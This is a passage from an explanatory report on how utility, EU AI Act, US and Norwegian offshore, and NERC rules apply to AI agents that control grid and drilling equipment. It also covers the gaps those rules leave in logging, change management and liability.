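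The order's definition of AI covers machine-based systems that pursue human-defined objectives by making predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence their environment. This definition seems broad enough to include a predictive controller built entirely from physical equations.

An inventory goes out of date when a supplier changes a model. The Commission's chair said utilities would file reports twice a year, but the order requires only the two initial filings. Even with reports every six months, an updated model could run for most of that time before the regulator learned of the change. Arizona's regulator is at an earlier stage. In March 2026 it opened an inquiry into utilities' use of AI, and it scheduled a workshop for October.

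### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act is binding law, and most of its requirements apply to systems it classes as high-risk. These include AI systems intended as safety components in the supply of electricity, gas, heating or water. The Act defines a safety component as one that fulfils a safety function, or whose failure or malfunction endangers health, safety or property.

An introductory passage in the Act describes safety components of critical infrastructure more narrowly, as those that directly protect the infrastructure or people but that the infrastructure can function without. It excludes systems used only for cybersecurity. Such passages help courts interpret the law but don't override its definitions.

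An agent that stops lines from overheating is probably a "safety component" under the Act, while one that only chooses when to buy cheap electricity for a battery probably isn't. Voltage control is harder to classify because a grid can't work without it, which would exclude it under the narrower description, but a bad voltage setting can damage property, which would bring it within the main definition. Functional-safety engineers also use different categories from the Act, so a separate relay behind the agent may change its engineering classification without taking it outside the Act.

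The software must also count as AI, which under the Act requires it to infer how to produce its outputs. The European Commission's non-binding guidelines exclude some established methods of mathematical optimisation, so the Act might not cover RTE's predictive controllers, although it would cover a neural network doing the same job. This distinction is a poor guide to danger, since both systems could command the same harmful setting.

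The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, moves the start of the high-risk duties for this group of systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The supplier will then have to document the system, manage its risks, build in automatic logging and human oversight, and show that it is accurate and robust enough. For critical infrastructure, the supplier normally assesses compliance itself, without an outside body.

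The utility will have to follow the supplier's instructions, assign trained people to oversee the system, monitor it and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. Six months may be too short for a transformer, because an agent that repeatedly overheats the insulation can do damage that appears years later. The logging rule also doesn't clearly require the supplier to record the actions its agent rejected.

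In the overnight case, much would depend on whether the update was a "substantial modification", meaning a change that the supplier had not planned for in its original assessment and that affects the system's compliance or intended purpose. Such a change requires a new assessment, but routine retraining within limits documented in advance does not. If the utility made a substantial modification itself, it would take on the supplier's duties. Systems on the market before the new date will come under these duties only if their design changes significantly afterwards, so an update could bring an older agent under the Act.

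The supplier would also have to report serious incidents, including serious damage to property, normally within 15 days. The deadline is two days for a "serious and irreversible" disruption of critical infrastructure. It is unclear whether a large blackout that ended after a few hours would count as irreversible.

Drilling probably falls outside the high-risk category in most cases. The Act's list includes the supply of gas, but not drilling or oil. An exploration well does not supply gas to anyone, though a lawyer could argue that an agent on a gas-producing well protects the supply. The Act can also cover AI through EU product-safety law, but the EU's machinery rules exclude equipment on mobile offshore units, such as drillships. A separate EU directive on offshore safety requires companies to assess major hazards before drilling, but sets no specific rules for AI.

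### Offshore drilling in the United States and Norway

On a rig, "operator" usually means the oil company in charge of the well, not the person at the controls. US offshore rules give that company many specific duties, including testing the blowout preventer regularly and training the people who control the well. In deep water, it must also monitor and record data on the blowout preventer, the mud system and, where tools are installed, conditions at the bottom of the well.

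The rule most relevant to autonomy requires a crew member, the rig supervisor or the operator's representative to keep continuous watch on the rig floor unless the well has been secured. Software may therefore run the drilling, but it can't replace the person keeping watch. Everyone on board must also have the authority to stop work they believe is dangerous.

US offshore operators must have a procedure for managing changes to equipment, operating procedures and working conditions. It has to cover the technical reason for a change, its effect on safety and who approved it. A new model that calculates safe pump rates should go through this process, but the rule doesn't mention software updates. An operator could overlook an update in good faith, especially if the screen and product name stayed the same.

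The supplier's liability is less clear. In a case that followed a fatal explosion on an offshore platform, a US appeals court ruled in 2017 that contractors could not face criminal charges under the offshore regulations at issue. A supplier could still be sued for negligence or breach of contract.

Norway's rules are also binding, but they focus on results. The oil company must ensure that everyone working for it, including contractors and their subcontractors, meets the safety requirements. Where a hazard needs more than one barrier, the barriers must be sufficiently independent of each other. An agent that calculated the pump rate and supplied the only estimate used in its safety check could fail this requirement, whatever kind of software it used.

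The Norwegian regulator, now called the Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority, recommends technical standards in its guidelines but does not require companies to follow them. A company can use another method if it shows that the result is at least as safe. The regulator has commissioned studies of drilling automation that cover human-centred design and how well drillers understand what the software is doing. These studies inform its supervision of companies but create no new duties.

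If the overnight update had fractured a well instead of destroying a transformer, a US inspector could check whether the operator had followed its change procedure and kept someone on the rig floor. A Norwegian inspector could ask more directly whether the operator had understood and controlled the risk from its supplier. The US approach makes some breaches easier to prove, while Norway's is better suited to software that the rule writers did not anticipate. Norway's approach depends heavily, however, on the regulator having enough expertise to challenge the operator's answer.

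US land wells have less protection than offshore wells. The federal standard that requires many chemical plants to manage process changes exempts oil and gas drilling, so safety on land depends largely on state rules and on general duties to keep workers safe. Five workers died in 2018 at the Pryor Trust well, which was on land.

### What the rules leave open

None of these rules sets a minimum success rate for a predictive remediation agent or a maximum rate of harmful false alarms, although New York requires utilities to disclose their testing and the AI Act will require an appropriate level of accuracy. A single threshold would be hard to choose because a false alarm that curtails a wind farm does much less harm than one that seals a well.

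Agents that learn are also a poor fit for the review process for automatic grid responses. A NERC standard requires grid operators to review a remedial action scheme before it enters service or its function changes, and to re-evaluate it at least every five years. An agent that computes each response from scratch may not count as such a scheme, even though its behaviour is harder to predict and can change quickly.

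These rules don't require a combined limit on what one supplier's agents can do across several companies at once. CIP-002 can impose stricter security once someone recognises the agents' combined control, but a secure agent can still send the same wrong command to 50 wind farms.

Access to evidence also depends largely on contracts. The North American standards require security logs and proof of compliance, but not a complete record of an agent's forecast and the alternatives it rejected. The EU's new product liability law lets courts order a manufacturer to disclose evidence, but a utility claiming for damage to its own transformer can't use this provision. The European Commission also dropped a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025. A utility that wants to replay an accident therefore needs a contract that requires the supplier to keep old model versions and let investigators run them.
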